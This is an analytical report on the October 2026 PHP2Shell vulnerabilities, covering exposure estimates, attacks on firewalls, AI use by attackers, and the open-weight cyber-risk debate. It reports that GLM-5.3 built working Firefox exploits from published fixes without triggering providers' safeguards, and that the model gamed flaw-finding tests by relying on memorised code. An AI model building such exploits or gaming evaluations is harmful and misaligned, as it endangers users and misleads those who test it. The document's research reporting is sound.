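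A percentage of websites is also a poor measure of the number of servers, because one server can hold thousands of small sites while a large site may use hundreds of servers. Surveys of public websites also miss the internal tools and built-in copies of PHP that an intruder might reach from inside a network. The 70% figure is therefore too high as an estimate of exploitable websites, and it does not measure exposure outside the public web.

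VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that analyses suspicious files and addresses, tried to count actual machines. Its count of 5.1 million is much lower than Censys's 42 million, partly because many services can share one internet address. The two companies presumably also detect PHP differently. VirusTotal's count covers systems visible from the internet and does not show whether any particular one was vulnerable.

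The 758,000 addresses with end-of-life versions are about 15% of VirusTotal's total. This is a minimum, because administrators can stop a server from revealing its PHP version. The 85,000 addresses visibly on the newest release before the emergency are less than 2%, although some of the others may have had older versions that a distributor was still patching.

Other estimates of the share on old versions are higher. Jardim put the worldwide share of PHP sites on older versions at roughly half. A scan of New Zealand websites on 22 October found that a third of those showing a PHP version ran one too old for any official fix, according to News Wire. That figure leaves out sites that hide their version, so it is hard to compare with VirusTotal's. The same scan found that most sites had not installed the fix, but it had come out only at 3 a.m. that day, New Zealand time.

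Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, based its 50% figure on systems that may not receive a patch. This is probably the least certain of these figures because it depends on what people will do. PHP's own fixes cover only versions 8.2 and later. Some distributors repair older versions, and some owners will move to a newer one, but other systems will stay unpatched. Half is plausible, given how many sites run old versions, but the actual share could be quite different.

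The owners of these old sites often have good reasons not to upgrade. A newer PHP version can break code written for an earlier one, and the developer who wrote that code may have left years ago. Jardim worried that a site nobody has updated for years is probably not being monitored either, so a break-in could go unnoticed for a long time. Mowshowitz expected many websites to go offline permanently, which would remove the danger but also the sites' content.

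Wiz expected organisations to struggle with patching PHP for some time, and compared PHP2Shell to Log4Shell, a flaw found in 2021 in Log4j, which many Java programs use. The comparison is a good one for patching, because PHP and Log4j both run in places that their users have forgotten or never knew about. It can't be used to estimate how many successful attacks would follow.

### The later PHP flaws

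Two days later, on 23 October, PHP announced a third flaw, CVE-2026-115560, which could also let an attacker run code on a server. Constantin (2026) reported on 26 October, in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*, that the project had decided against another emergency release.

The flaw affected only sites with an unusual combination of settings and application code. Elizabeth Barron, the PHP Foundation's executive director, said the foundation did not expect to find this combination in practice. The PHP project suggested turning off the feature that tracks file upload progress until the fix arrived in a routine release. Some administrators had already turned it off as a temporary defence against one of the first two flaws, and they had nothing more to do.

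This was probably the right decision. A second emergency within a week would have sent every distributor and hosting company back to work for a flaw that threatened very few sites. But the decision left a publicly known critical flaw without an official fix for almost four weeks, which would have been indefensible for PHP2Shell itself.

The routine release came four weeks after the emergency one and fixed seven critical flaws, including the one left by the incomplete repair of PHP2Shell, so even administrators who had updated within hours in October had to update again. According to Arghire, a successful attack could crash a PHP worker, one of the processes that handle visitors' requests, or run code with that worker's permissions. On a well-configured server those permissions are limited, so an attacker would need another weakness to control the whole machine. Many servers are less carefully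 configured, and even a worker can usually read the site's database.

phpAfterShell followed four days later. In *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell’s Attack Path*, Arghire (2026) described a flaw that could arise when something interrupted PHP while it was replacing stored session data (the record a site keeps of a visitor from one page to the next). According to the headline, the flaw gave attackers another way to use a method PHP2Shell had already revealed.

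More flaws are often found after a famous one, because many researchers look at the same code at once and a fix in one place draws attention to similar mistakes nearby. An owner who treated October's update as a one-off emergency, or paid someone to do it once, would have missed the later fixes.

### The cost of haste

Administrators had to install the repeated updates on top of other patches. Microsoft alone patched more than 1,400 flaws that October, according to a headline on Krebs on Security, and companies running their own GitLab servers had two urgent updates to install within ten days.

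Much of the PHP work happened at night or at very short notice. Large companies can divide such work into shifts, but a small site may have one volunteer who also has a day job. Kahle called the Internet Archive's staff heroes and said many other organisations had people like them. He also wrote that there could have been "no lights, no traffic signals", but there is little public evidence for this.

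The strain lasted beyond that week. On 30 October Sabin's report for Axios described security staff burning out, and by 1 December Reuters was reporting in Claims Journal that overwhelmed firms had turned away hacking victims. PHP was only part of the cause, since many kinds of break-in contributed. But the specialists who help companies install emergency fixes are often the same people who investigate break-ins at companies that patched too late, so a rush of patching can leave fewer of them free to respond to attacks.

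Hurried updates can also break things. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) describes failures at Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA between 11 and 17 November. In the same week, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of US flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were connected or caused by a cyberattack.

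The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the race to patch flaws that AI had found. This is the best evidence that haste caused an outage, but it concerns only one of the five organisations. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its own failure. The cluster may be largely a coincidence, since big computer systems fail fairly often and people notice more when several fail in one week. There is also no public sign that the NSA's staff were installing a PHP update at the time, as the outage came before PHP's November release.

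Still, the agency that told everyone in October to patch immediately had an outage in November caused by its own patching. Its advice was right for PHP2Shell, where a site would usually have lost a few hours to a failed update but could have lost all its data to a successful attack. For a flaw that is hard to exploit, or a system that people cannot do without, a day of testing may be worth the extra exposure. A common compromise is to update a few less important servers first and the rest some hours later if nothing breaks. Most operators who knew where their PHP was running could have done this in October and still finished well before outside experts had working exploits.

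## What attackers did with the flaws

Attackers tried millions of times to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws in October 2026, but few successful attacks have become public. In the largest documented attack, somebody took over about 25 machines. Nearly all were firewalls (devices that control traffic between a network and the internet) rather than websites.

News reports used the word "exploited" for events of very different seriousness. An *exploitation attempt* is a request that tries to use a flaw, whether or not it works. A *honeypot* is a decoy server set up to record attacks, so a successful attack on one proves that an exploit can work but harms nobody. A successful attack on a real system gives the attacker control of it or access to someone else's data. The harm may still be small if the attacker does nothing further or the owner notices in time. Measuring harm requires figures such as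 records stolen, money lost or days offline.

### The attempt on 17 October

*PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) reports that MadPot, Amazon's network of honeypots, recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, three days before their catalogue numbers leaked. The traffic came through a commercial anonymisation network. Amazon's researchers took this as a sign of a malicious actor but did not know how that person had learned about the flaws, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026).

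An anonymised address is fairly weak evidence of malice, because security researchers hide their addresses too. By 17 October many people had a legitimate reason to know about the flaws. Distributors and security companies were preparing under the embargo, and Chainguard had found the problem independently the night before. One of these people could have carelessly tested an exploit on a server that turned out to be Amazon's, someone could have leaked the details to an attacker, or an attacker could have found the flaw alone, as several research teams had. The information Amazon has released is consistent with all three explanations.

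More attempts reached Amazon's honeypots from about 02:00 UTC on 21 October, 12 hours before the official release. They varied enough that Amazon suspected several actors. They began six hours after Calif accidentally published its video and more than five hours before Chainguard published its repaired builds, so Chainguard's decision cannot have caused the first attempts. Amazon could not tell whether any of these early attempts would have worked on a real system.

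Another early record looks more innocent. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, keeps a running count in *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026). Its sensors recorded the first related activity at 08:36 UTC that morning. The sender had labelled the traffic as a PHP2Shell scan, which a criminal would have little reason to do.

Amazon advised organisations to search their records for signs of a break-in, going back to at least 17 October. That is sensible whoever was behind the first attempt, since searching four more days of logs takes little extra work.

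### Millions of attempts

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, reported the highest numbers. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that it saw thousands of attempts in the 10 hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, and hundreds of thousands within two hours. By the time he posted, late on Wednesday in the US, the count was in the millions.

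Other observers saw smaller parts of the internet. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* gives figures from the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab, which runs honeypots and monitors unused internet addresses.

| Observer | Period | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | To late 21 October, US time | Millions of attempts | Riley |
| Defiant, maker of the Wordfence firewall for WordPress | To 22 October | More than 74,000 blocked attempts and probes | Riley |
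| Delft Threat Intelligence Lab | To the morning of 26 October | More than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries | SC Media UK |
| GreyNoise | 21 to 28 October | 209,276 attempts from 414 attacker addresses | GreyNoise |

Counts like these mostly reflect how easy it is to send a request. GreyNoise's figures average about 500 attempts per address, which suggests automated tools run by a fairly small number of people. Some of the traffic presumably came from researchers, or from companies checking their own servers.

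In the Delft data, 171 of about 600 addresses had moved from probing to sending code for the server to run. The busiest hour up to then was on the morning of 26 October, with more than 5,100 requests, so interest was still growing five days after the release. Denis Calderone, chief technology officer of the security company Suzu Labs, thought this probably meant that someone had an exploit they believed was working. He also warned that a large number of attempts, a working exploit for one server, and a mass attack on many kinds of server are different things.

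One of the smallest campaigns may have been among the more serious. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) describes a report by the security company CYFIRMA on slow, deliberate scanning of 216 systems from 21 hijacked machines. The targets included governments, banks and airports. CYFIRMA linked the activity to North Korea's Lazarus Group with "moderate confidence". The careful choice of targets suggests that whoever ran the scans meant to break in, but CYFIRMA did not report any successful break-ins.

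### Why so few attempts worked

On 22 October, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said they had not seen a successful attack. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, said that when the agency was planning for the release, it had expected attackers to move much faster (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*).

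Matt Suiche, a researcher at the security startup Tolmo, said his team had built an exploit in less than a day. But Wiz's researchers had found that an exploit that works on one server may fail on another, depending on the PHP version, the settings and how busy the server is. Most attackers were sending the same requests to huge numbers of different servers.

WordPress is the best test of this kind of attack, because it is so common and Calif had shown that an exploit was possible. By 22 October, Defiant had seen no confirmed compromises across the more than 5 million WordPress sites it protects. All of those sites had a firewall that was blocking the attempts, so this is weaker evidence about sites without one. Eight days later, Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* that attackers had still not compromised any WordPress site. A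 few break-ins could have gone unnoticed, but a mass takeover would have been hard to miss.

### Successes on decoys and in the laboratory

Adel Karimi, who works at the AI search company Perplexity, recorded 35 successful attacks on his honeypots (decoy servers) by 26 October. His evidence is unusually good because he could trace each success from the incoming request to the program it started on the server. He stressed that he had made the honeypots easy targets by running an unpatched version of PHP with a single process handling all requests, whereas a busy website has many. His results show that attackers had working exploits within five days of the release, but those exploits might not work on ordinary servers.

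At 05:14 UTC on 28 October, a week after the release, GreyNoise confirmed the first successful attack on its deliberately vulnerable sensors. By that evening it had confirmed two, both from the same address. The next day, Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that GreyNoise had counted at least six, and also reported an alleged breach of government-affiliated servers. GreyNoise counts only successful attacks on its own sensors, so the other four presumably hit decoys too, though a reader of the news story could easily have thought there were six real victims.

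When CISA added the PHP2Shell flaws to its catalogue on 26 October, no public report had described a confirmed attack on a real system. The agency presumably relied on the decoy results or on evidence it did not publish.

The most capable publicly described exploit apparently never reached attackers. The insurer Beazley reported on 25 October that the security company Trail of Bits had it and had not released it. Dan Guido, who runs Trail of Bits, called it "production-grade" and said it worked on servers with ordinary settings, normal memory protections and real traffic, and with both of the common ways of running PHP. Trail of Bits sells security work, so it gains from appearing skilled, but it had also been auditing PHP and was well placed to build such an exploit. If Guido is right, most PHP servers were protected because a good exploit is hard to write, and they will lose that protection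 if someone less careful writes one.

Jake Knott of watchTowr said that week that what mattered was whether "reliable, indiscriminate exploitation" was happening, and that it definitely was not. Sophos, another security company, agreed that PHP2Shell had not become the mass attack many had expected.

### The European government agency

Unit 42's *Threat Brief* (2026), published on 23 October by the research group of the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks, linked the PHP2Shell flaws to an attack on a European government body. For two days, that body appeared to be the first serious victim of the flaws. Within two hours of getting in, the attackers had reached password hashes (scrambled copies of passwords) and the secrets used for multi-factor login.

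Unit 42 withdrew the link on 25 October. A spokesperson told The Hacker News that researchers had seen an attack involving a vulnerable PHP application and had concluded that the attacker used PHP2Shell, but could not confirm that this was how the attacker got in. Unit 42 did not withdraw its account of the break-in, which harmed the agency, but the case is no longer evidence about the PHP flaws.

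Other investigators could easily make the same mistake, because PHP runs on most websites and most copies had not yet received the fix. Almost any website hacked that week, by whatever method, was therefore likely to be running a vulnerable version. An investigator needs traces of the exploit itself to show that PHP2Shell was responsible.

### The attacks on firewalls

The Israeli security company Dream recovered an attacker's tools and logs, including a version of the PHP2Shell exploit built for one make of firewall. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that a search for targets found about 19,000 firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet, about 5,000 of which revealed their software version. The attacker kept only devices in the US, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea with suitable versions, which left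 240.

According to Greig, the attacker compromised 24 of the firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October. That success rate, one in ten, is very high compared with that of the attempts against websites, probably because firewalls of the same model and version are nearly identical, so an exploit that works on one should work on many others. To gain full control, the attacker needed both PHP2Shell and a second flaw, Fragnesia, in the underlying Linux system.

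On 22 of the 24 firewalls, the attacker only left a way to get back in later. The other two appeared to belong to a US government-affiliated organisation that Dream did not name. One crashed and never came back online, and the attacker returned to the other repeatedly.

Dream published slightly lower totals of 25 servers, three of them in the government-affiliated environment. The larger figures may include one more machine behind the firewalls, which would explain why both are higher by one.

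The takeover of the firewalls seems well supported, but it is less clear how far the attacker got inside the organisation. Dream wrote that the recovered files confirmed the theft of login details and that the attacker probably still had access to the internal network. But it also wrote that the damage would go far beyond the firewalls "if any of these attacks worked", which seems inconsistent with calling the theft confirmed. The deeper intrusion is plausible, but Dream could not establish its full extent.

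Dream sells security services, and most of its evidence comes from the attacker's own logs, but other sources offer some support. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026) reports that on 28 October Palo Alto Networks warned that attackers were exploiting its firewalls' management pages. On the same day CISA added Fragnesia to its catalogue and noted that attackers could combine it with PHP2Shell. CISA declined to comment on Dream's report.

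Dream had not named the firewall's maker. The Hacker News inferred that it was Palo Alto Networks, because the timing fitted and no other firewall company had reported attacks on its products. Later coverage treated Dream's case and the attacks Palo Alto Networks had reported as the same. The best-documented real break-in therefore appears to have involved devices made by Palo Alto Networks, whose researchers had wrongly linked PHP2Shell to someone else's break-in.

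Many owners of these firewalls could not have prevented the attack by updating quickly. The devices ran a version of PHP that the PHP project no longer fixes, so the fix had to come from Palo Alto Networks. On 29 October, fixes for 6 of the 20 affected release lines were still about a day away. Owners could have protected themselves by keeping the management page off the public internet, and Palo Alto Networks said the risk was highest where the page was exposed.

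Amazon argued that organisations should now measure the time they take to patch in hours, because the usual deadlines of 7 or 30 days for critical flaws assume that attackers take longer than they now do. The firewall case partly supports this. The attacks came two or three days after PHP's release, so a 7-day deadline would have been too long, but a deadline of a few hours would not have helped owners who had no patch to install.

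When SC Media UK wrote on the afternoon of 26 October that there were no known public reports of a successful attack, the attacker had already controlled most of the 24 firewalls for two or three days.

### The record after October

The headline of Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), published in Tom's Hardware on 4 November, also included the words "new PHP2Shell chained exploit ravages servers". A chained exploit combines several flaws, so the phrase almost certainly refers to the combination of PHP2Shell and Fragnesia that Dream had reported a week earlier. "Ravages" overstates the scale of that attack, which was serious for the organisations concerned but reached about 25 machines, out of tens of millions of PHP services on the internet.

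Three weeks later, on 25 November, *Palo Alto Networks Patches Fragnesia Flaw Used to Root Firewalls* (Arghire, 2026) still put the number of servers known to have been hit at 25. It also reported that Palo Alto Networks had fixed the second flaw, Fragnesia. The fix came almost a month after CISA's warning, although the flaw had been public since May.

The true number of victims is probably higher, because companies often take months to discover a break-in and many never announce it. The owners of the 22 firewalls on which the attacker only left a way back in, for example, might not notice the compromise for a long time. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo expected new uses of the PHP flaws to keep appearing for many months, particularly on devices that no longer receive updates.

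### How much the attackers relied on AI

Dream found Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code installed on the attacker's machines. It also found an attack platform set up to use models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi. The attacker had nearly 40 custom scripts, and their consistent structure and comments suggested to Dream that a model had helped write them.

AI probably played some part, but an installed program does not show what somebody did with it, and by late 2026 so much ordinary software was AI-written that the style of the code proves little about an attack. Dream's evidence also did not show whether the attacker could have built the exploit without a model. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have released open-weight models, but the attacker may have used them through the companies' online services, where the companies could in principle see the requests.

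Dream also cited the Chinese models, along with the language and the other tools, as evidence that the attacker was Chinese. The models are weak evidence because people all over the world use them. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Expel who had been following the PHP attacks closely, gave better support when he said the report seemed to describe a Chinese group already known for attacking firewalls and similar devices.

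Unit 42 also believed that an AI agent had carried out part of the attack on the European agency, because the commands arrived in batches formatted for a program to read. The withdrawal did not affect this evidence, which does not depend on how the attacker got in. However, an ordinary script can produce similar patterns. In both cases AI may have saved the attackers a lot of time, but neither Dream nor Unit 42 measured how much.

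### Binance, GMO and Anthropic's Slack

Accounts of Black October often mention three incidents alongside the PHP attacks: the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, a breach at the Japanese internet group GMO, and a red team's entry into Anthropic's internal messaging system, Slack. The published investigations of PHP2Shell attacks, including those by Dream, GreyNoise and Amazon, do not connect the flaws to any of these three incidents.

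The $6.3 billion Binance theft caused by far the clearest measurable harm of anything grouped under the name "Black October", which is why it dominates later accounts. But the size of the theft does not show how it was carried out, and general descriptions of the month's breaches as the work of AI tools are not evidence that these thieves used AI. Showing that would take evidence like the tools and logs that Dream recovered.

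Without traces of the exploit, the breach at GMO should not be counted as a PHP2Shell attack. GMO's businesses include web hosting, so PHP is a plausible way in, but a victim's use of PHP is weak evidence. Unit 42 reached a wrong conclusion by relying on it. The date of the breach alone is also not enough to conclude that AI was involved.

The Anthropic case differs because it involved a red team, which imitates attackers to test an organisation's defences. The team found a way in, which is worrying at a company that holds some of the most capable models. Its success is not evidence of what criminals did in October, even if the team used AI.

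### Was the alarm an overreaction?

The headline of Irei's TechTarget piece of 3 December asked whether PHP2Shell had been a "real emergency or mass hysteria". Six weeks after the release, it was easy to argue that people had overreacted. Governments had told operators to disconnect systems they could not update, hundreds of websites had closed, and banks and airlines in Japan had taken services offline. By then, the best-documented attack had reached about 25 machines. Many warnings had also relied on the 70% figure, which overstated the danger.

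The main reply is that little happened because people prepared, and that a successful defence always looks like an overreaction afterwards. Its supporters can point to the year-2000 bug. Many older programs stored years as two digits, and engineers feared they would fail when 1999 became 2000. Organisations spent years and hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Few serious failures followed, and some people concluded that the danger had been imaginary.

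That is a fair warning against judging by results alone, but the year-2000 case also poses a problem for the argument. Some countries spent much less on repairs than others and did not obviously suffer more. If preparation had been the main reason little went wrong, those countries should have done noticeably worse.

A week after the release, tens of millions of PHP services were still not confirmed as patched, and attackers were sending enormous numbers of requests. If unpatched servers had been easy to take over, a wave of hacked websites should have appeared by November. No such wave appeared, and patching alone cannot explain why.

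Some unpatched servers were still protected. Cloudflare had switched on its blocking rules before the release, which covered many sites whose owners had done nothing. Suppliers had been given two months of secrecy to prepare, and Trail of Bits kept its exploit private, which would also have helped people who never updated.

The remaining explanation, and probably an important one, is that the flaws were hard to use at scale. The BSI had expected faster attacks and was helping to plan the response, so it had no obvious motive to play the flaws down afterwards. If this explanation is right, the danger was smaller than people feared, regardless of how well they had prepared.

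The people giving advice on 21 October could not have known that attackers would struggle, so the attackers' difficulties do not show that the response was unreasonable. Urging everyone to update was clearly right, but the advice to disconnect is harder to defend for hospitals and public services. Some security companies and news outlets encouraged the popular but false idea that the flaws let anyone take over most of the web.

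Better evidence could settle much of the disagreement, and some of that evidence probably already exists. Cloudflare and Defiant could test a sample of the requests they blocked against unpatched servers with common settings. If many of the requests worked, the firewalls prevented a great deal of harm, but if almost none did, most sites would have been safe without them.

Hosting companies could compare break-ins on patched and unpatched servers of the same kind, counting only servers that had no firewall in front of them. They would need to search for hidden access as well as visible damage, going back to 17 October. A much higher break-in rate among the unpatched servers would support the view that preparation mattered. Insurers could also help, because they often learn how an attacker got in before they pay a claim. The rise in breaches that most of the firms surveyed by Reuters reported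 would be much more informative if those firms also published the causes.

A reliable public exploit would be a harsher test of how dangerous PHP2Shell is, because many old servers will still be unpatched when one appears. If attackers then take over large numbers of them, the October warnings will look justified, and the owners who updated will have avoided real harm. If most of those servers are still not compromised, it will be much harder to argue that PHP2Shell was ever a threat to most websites.

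## What Lambert argued about open-weight models, and the replies

Nathan Lambert builds and writes about open models. He helped develop OLMo, a family of language models whose makers publish the training data and code along with the weights, and started the ATOM Project, a campaign for more open models from the US. On 22 October, the day after the PHP release, he gave a guest lecture to an AI safety class at Harvard. In his slides, *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), he argues that openness helps science and, over time, safety, and that the US is losing its hold on AI research by keeping its models closed. He also admits that open models were a distinctive career path for someone who had not been an AI insider.

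The slides also list other people's motives for supporting open models. Investors and large companies have commercial reasons, some people fear that a few organisations will control a very powerful technology, and others think nobody should control it. Someone with any of these motives can still accept that open models help attackers.

A ban on open releases would hurt Lambert's work, so his reassurances warrant some caution. So do Anthropic's warnings, since Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones.

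Lambert did not dismiss the danger at first. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in Interconnects in April, he called the prospect of an open model at the level of Claude Mythos "admittedly more nuanced" than earlier scares about open models, which had concerned more hypothetical risks, such as help with biological weapons.

### GLM-5.3 and the claim of 6 October

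One open-weight model in the debate was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI. On 14 August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it wanted to test and strengthen its controls first. Z.ai released the weights at the end of August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models that are best at exploiting flaws.

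On 6 October, two weeks before the PHP release, Lambert published a post called *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. He wrote that Anthropic had previewed Claude Mythos as though it could destabilise society in the wrong hands, and that this seemed to have been wrong. He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level "by all measures" and that anyone had been able to download it for over a month, yet he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected that such a release would have clearly increased security incidents, but by accelerating existing trends rather than causing a sudden jump in risk.

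Lambert also argued that people who warned about open models had in effect predicted that current open models would cripple the world's computer systems, a claim that events could disprove. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, notes that Lambert admitted he had much to learn about the security industry and thought the true answer would take years.

The argument assumes that GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Mythos, and that an open release of Mythos in April would have done about as much harm as GLM-5.3 did in September. The second assumption is weaker, because defenders had used the months in between to find flaws. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's analysis of the model, reports that participants in Project Glasswing had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. An open release in April would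 have given attackers the model on the same day those defenders got it. It would also have given it to every defender Anthropic had left out, but flaws take time to repair after they are found, and the PHP repair alone took about ten weeks.

A month is also a short time to look for harm, since companies often take months to discover a break-in. Blanco points out that an attack can happen without anyone linking it to a particular model.

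Lambert's own prediction is also hard to prove wrong, because almost any outcome short of a general collapse would fit it. He allowed for more incidents, so the break-ins reported in October don't refute him, and he gave no figure for how large an acceleration would count as a jump.

### How close GLM-5.3 came to Claude Mythos

Anthropic's tests support the first assumption fairly well. According to Blanco, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview (the version announced in April) did so in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On 100 other tasks, GLM-5.3 gained full control of a program's execution in 4% of attempts and Mythos in 6%, while the older models Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did.

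Anthropic also had an expert work with GLM-5.3 for a day. With less than an hour of the expert's attention, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic says it reported the flaws to the browser's maker.

Other organisations have tried to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones in this kind of work. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared GLM-5.2, released in June, with a closed model from February. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a similar comparison in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the research group Epoch AI used its index of cyber ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry).

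| Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | About 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | About 4 months | CAISI, according to Blanco |
| GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap seems to be shrinking. A four-month lag in August would put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, but a lag of six or seven months would make it roughly equal to the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos. "By all measures" was therefore too strong for Lambert's argument. GLM-5.3 seems to be very close to Mythos at building exploits and may be further behind at other parts of an attack.

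Results from the security company Irregular support the same conclusion. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but the model never completed the other ten attacks.

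Irregular also found a problem with tests of flaw-finding. Its researchers put flaws into open-source code and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had used code it had memorised, presumably in training. A model that has memorised the original code can spot the change, but this doesn't work for a real undiscovered flaw, which is in the original too. Scores on such tests may exaggerate how well any model finds new flaws. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so the comparison between open and closed models may be less affected.

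### The post of 30 October

Lambert's post of 6 October drew steady criticism before the PHP flaws became public, and much more afterwards. On 25 October, in the podcast episode *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), he and his colleague Florian Brand asked whether they had been wrong about open models and why security experts talked about the month so differently from AI experts. The episode linked to widely differing views, including an essay by Azeem Azhar called "The internet's Wuhan moment" and a post by the threat analyst John Hultquist, which the podcast's notes describe as saying that PHP "hasn't caused a disaster yet".

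Five days later Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his earlier passage but was nervous about it. He said he was not a security expert and saw a fine line between technology companies having to work extra hard and public infrastructure failing. He put October on the safer side of that line. He took even the report that incident responders were strained as a sign of "the system working", since it meant more people were helping to patch the internet. That reading now looks wrong, because by 1 December overwhelmed firms were turning hacking victims away.

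Lambert mentioned the Binance theft but gave it little weight, because the cryptocurrency industry has had large thefts for years. This seems reasonable, since investigators had not publicly tied the theft to the PHP flaws.

After some critics told Lambert that nobody in AI safety had ever predicted a true disaster, he looked back and found Rob Wiblin using the word "disaster" in April. That answers the criticism for at least one prominent person. His other example of exaggeration, Anthropic's warning that the consequences could be severe, is less convincing because Anthropic presented it as a possibility. Lambert replies that what matters is how people hear a warning, and that the US government had come to see Mythos as a cyber weapon. This doesn't show that the warning was false, though it may be a fair complaint about its effects.

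Lambert considered Zvi Mowshowitz's prediction of chaos more reasonable because some chaos had already arrived. He wrote that it had so far mainly affected those who run large digital products, but that this could change.

Lambert now says he should have defined "fine" and given more credit to the people in AI safety who had discussed a new era of instability in reasonable terms. He expects that the software industry will have to change how it works, at considerable cost. He thinks "fine" is still a good description for readers who already expected a hard period. For other readers, he thinks it understates what is coming.

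He then describes his view as closer to the idea that open models "are providing balance" between attack and defence. This is a stronger claim than his 6 October argument that GLM-5.3 did little harm, for which he only needed to point to a lack of known attacks. He now needs evidence that defenders gained something from open models that they couldn't have got from closed ones.

### Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3

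Lambert was nervous partly because of an experiment Epoch AI had published the day before. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could use the patch gap to attack Firefox. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes fixes in its source code before it ships the version that contains them. Users can do nothing in the meantime because there is no update to install.

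Cornelißen (2026), in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, describes the design in more detail. Mozilla labels these fixes as ordinary improvements without saying what they repair. Epoch gave the model a version of Firefox, some simple tools and everything that was public on the day that version was released. It told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached users. The model then worked alone, with up to 48 hours to build a web page that could read a file from the computer of anyone who opened it.

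The model succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took about 12 hours, and a successful attack cost about $1,000 per version. Firefox has about 200 million users. An attacker with this ability could steal saved passwords and log in to some services as the victim.

To attack the most recent versions, the model needed an undisclosed flaw as well as a published fix, and it found the same undisclosed flaw in every attempt. Keeping fixes secret for longer would therefore solve only part of the problem. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect this to make similar attacks harder, but they had not tested the new version.

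The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, partly to build a realistic test environment. A criminal wouldn't need to repeat all of that, since much of it served the research, but someone starting from nothing would probably spend well over $1,000 on a first success. The same approach failed against Chrome after Epoch spent roughly another $100,000. Ament and colleagues warn that this is weak evidence of Chrome's safety, because better instructions or a stronger model might have worked.

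Epoch ran the model through several commercial providers, including Z.ai, and none of their safeguards reacted. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but they say a real attacker's actions would have looked the same. This reflects poorly on Z.ai's precautions. Baptista and Chen report that the company had promised systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and these should have worked best on its own servers.

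The experiment also gives some idea of how far open models lag behind closed ones on this task. Ament and colleagues write that using the patch gap once took a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a closed model. A model that can do it became available for anyone to download at the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Closed models may still be ahead on harder versions of the task. Anthropic has shown Mythos working from fixes to Windows, whose source code is not public, and Epoch has not tried this with an open model.

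Lambert used the Firefox result to argue that several steps have to succeed before an exploit does harm. An attacker would still have to set up a malicious page and get people to visit it. That is true, but criminals have been luring people to such pages for decades, so this is probably easier than building the exploit. Firefox users once got far more protection from the difficulty of building one.

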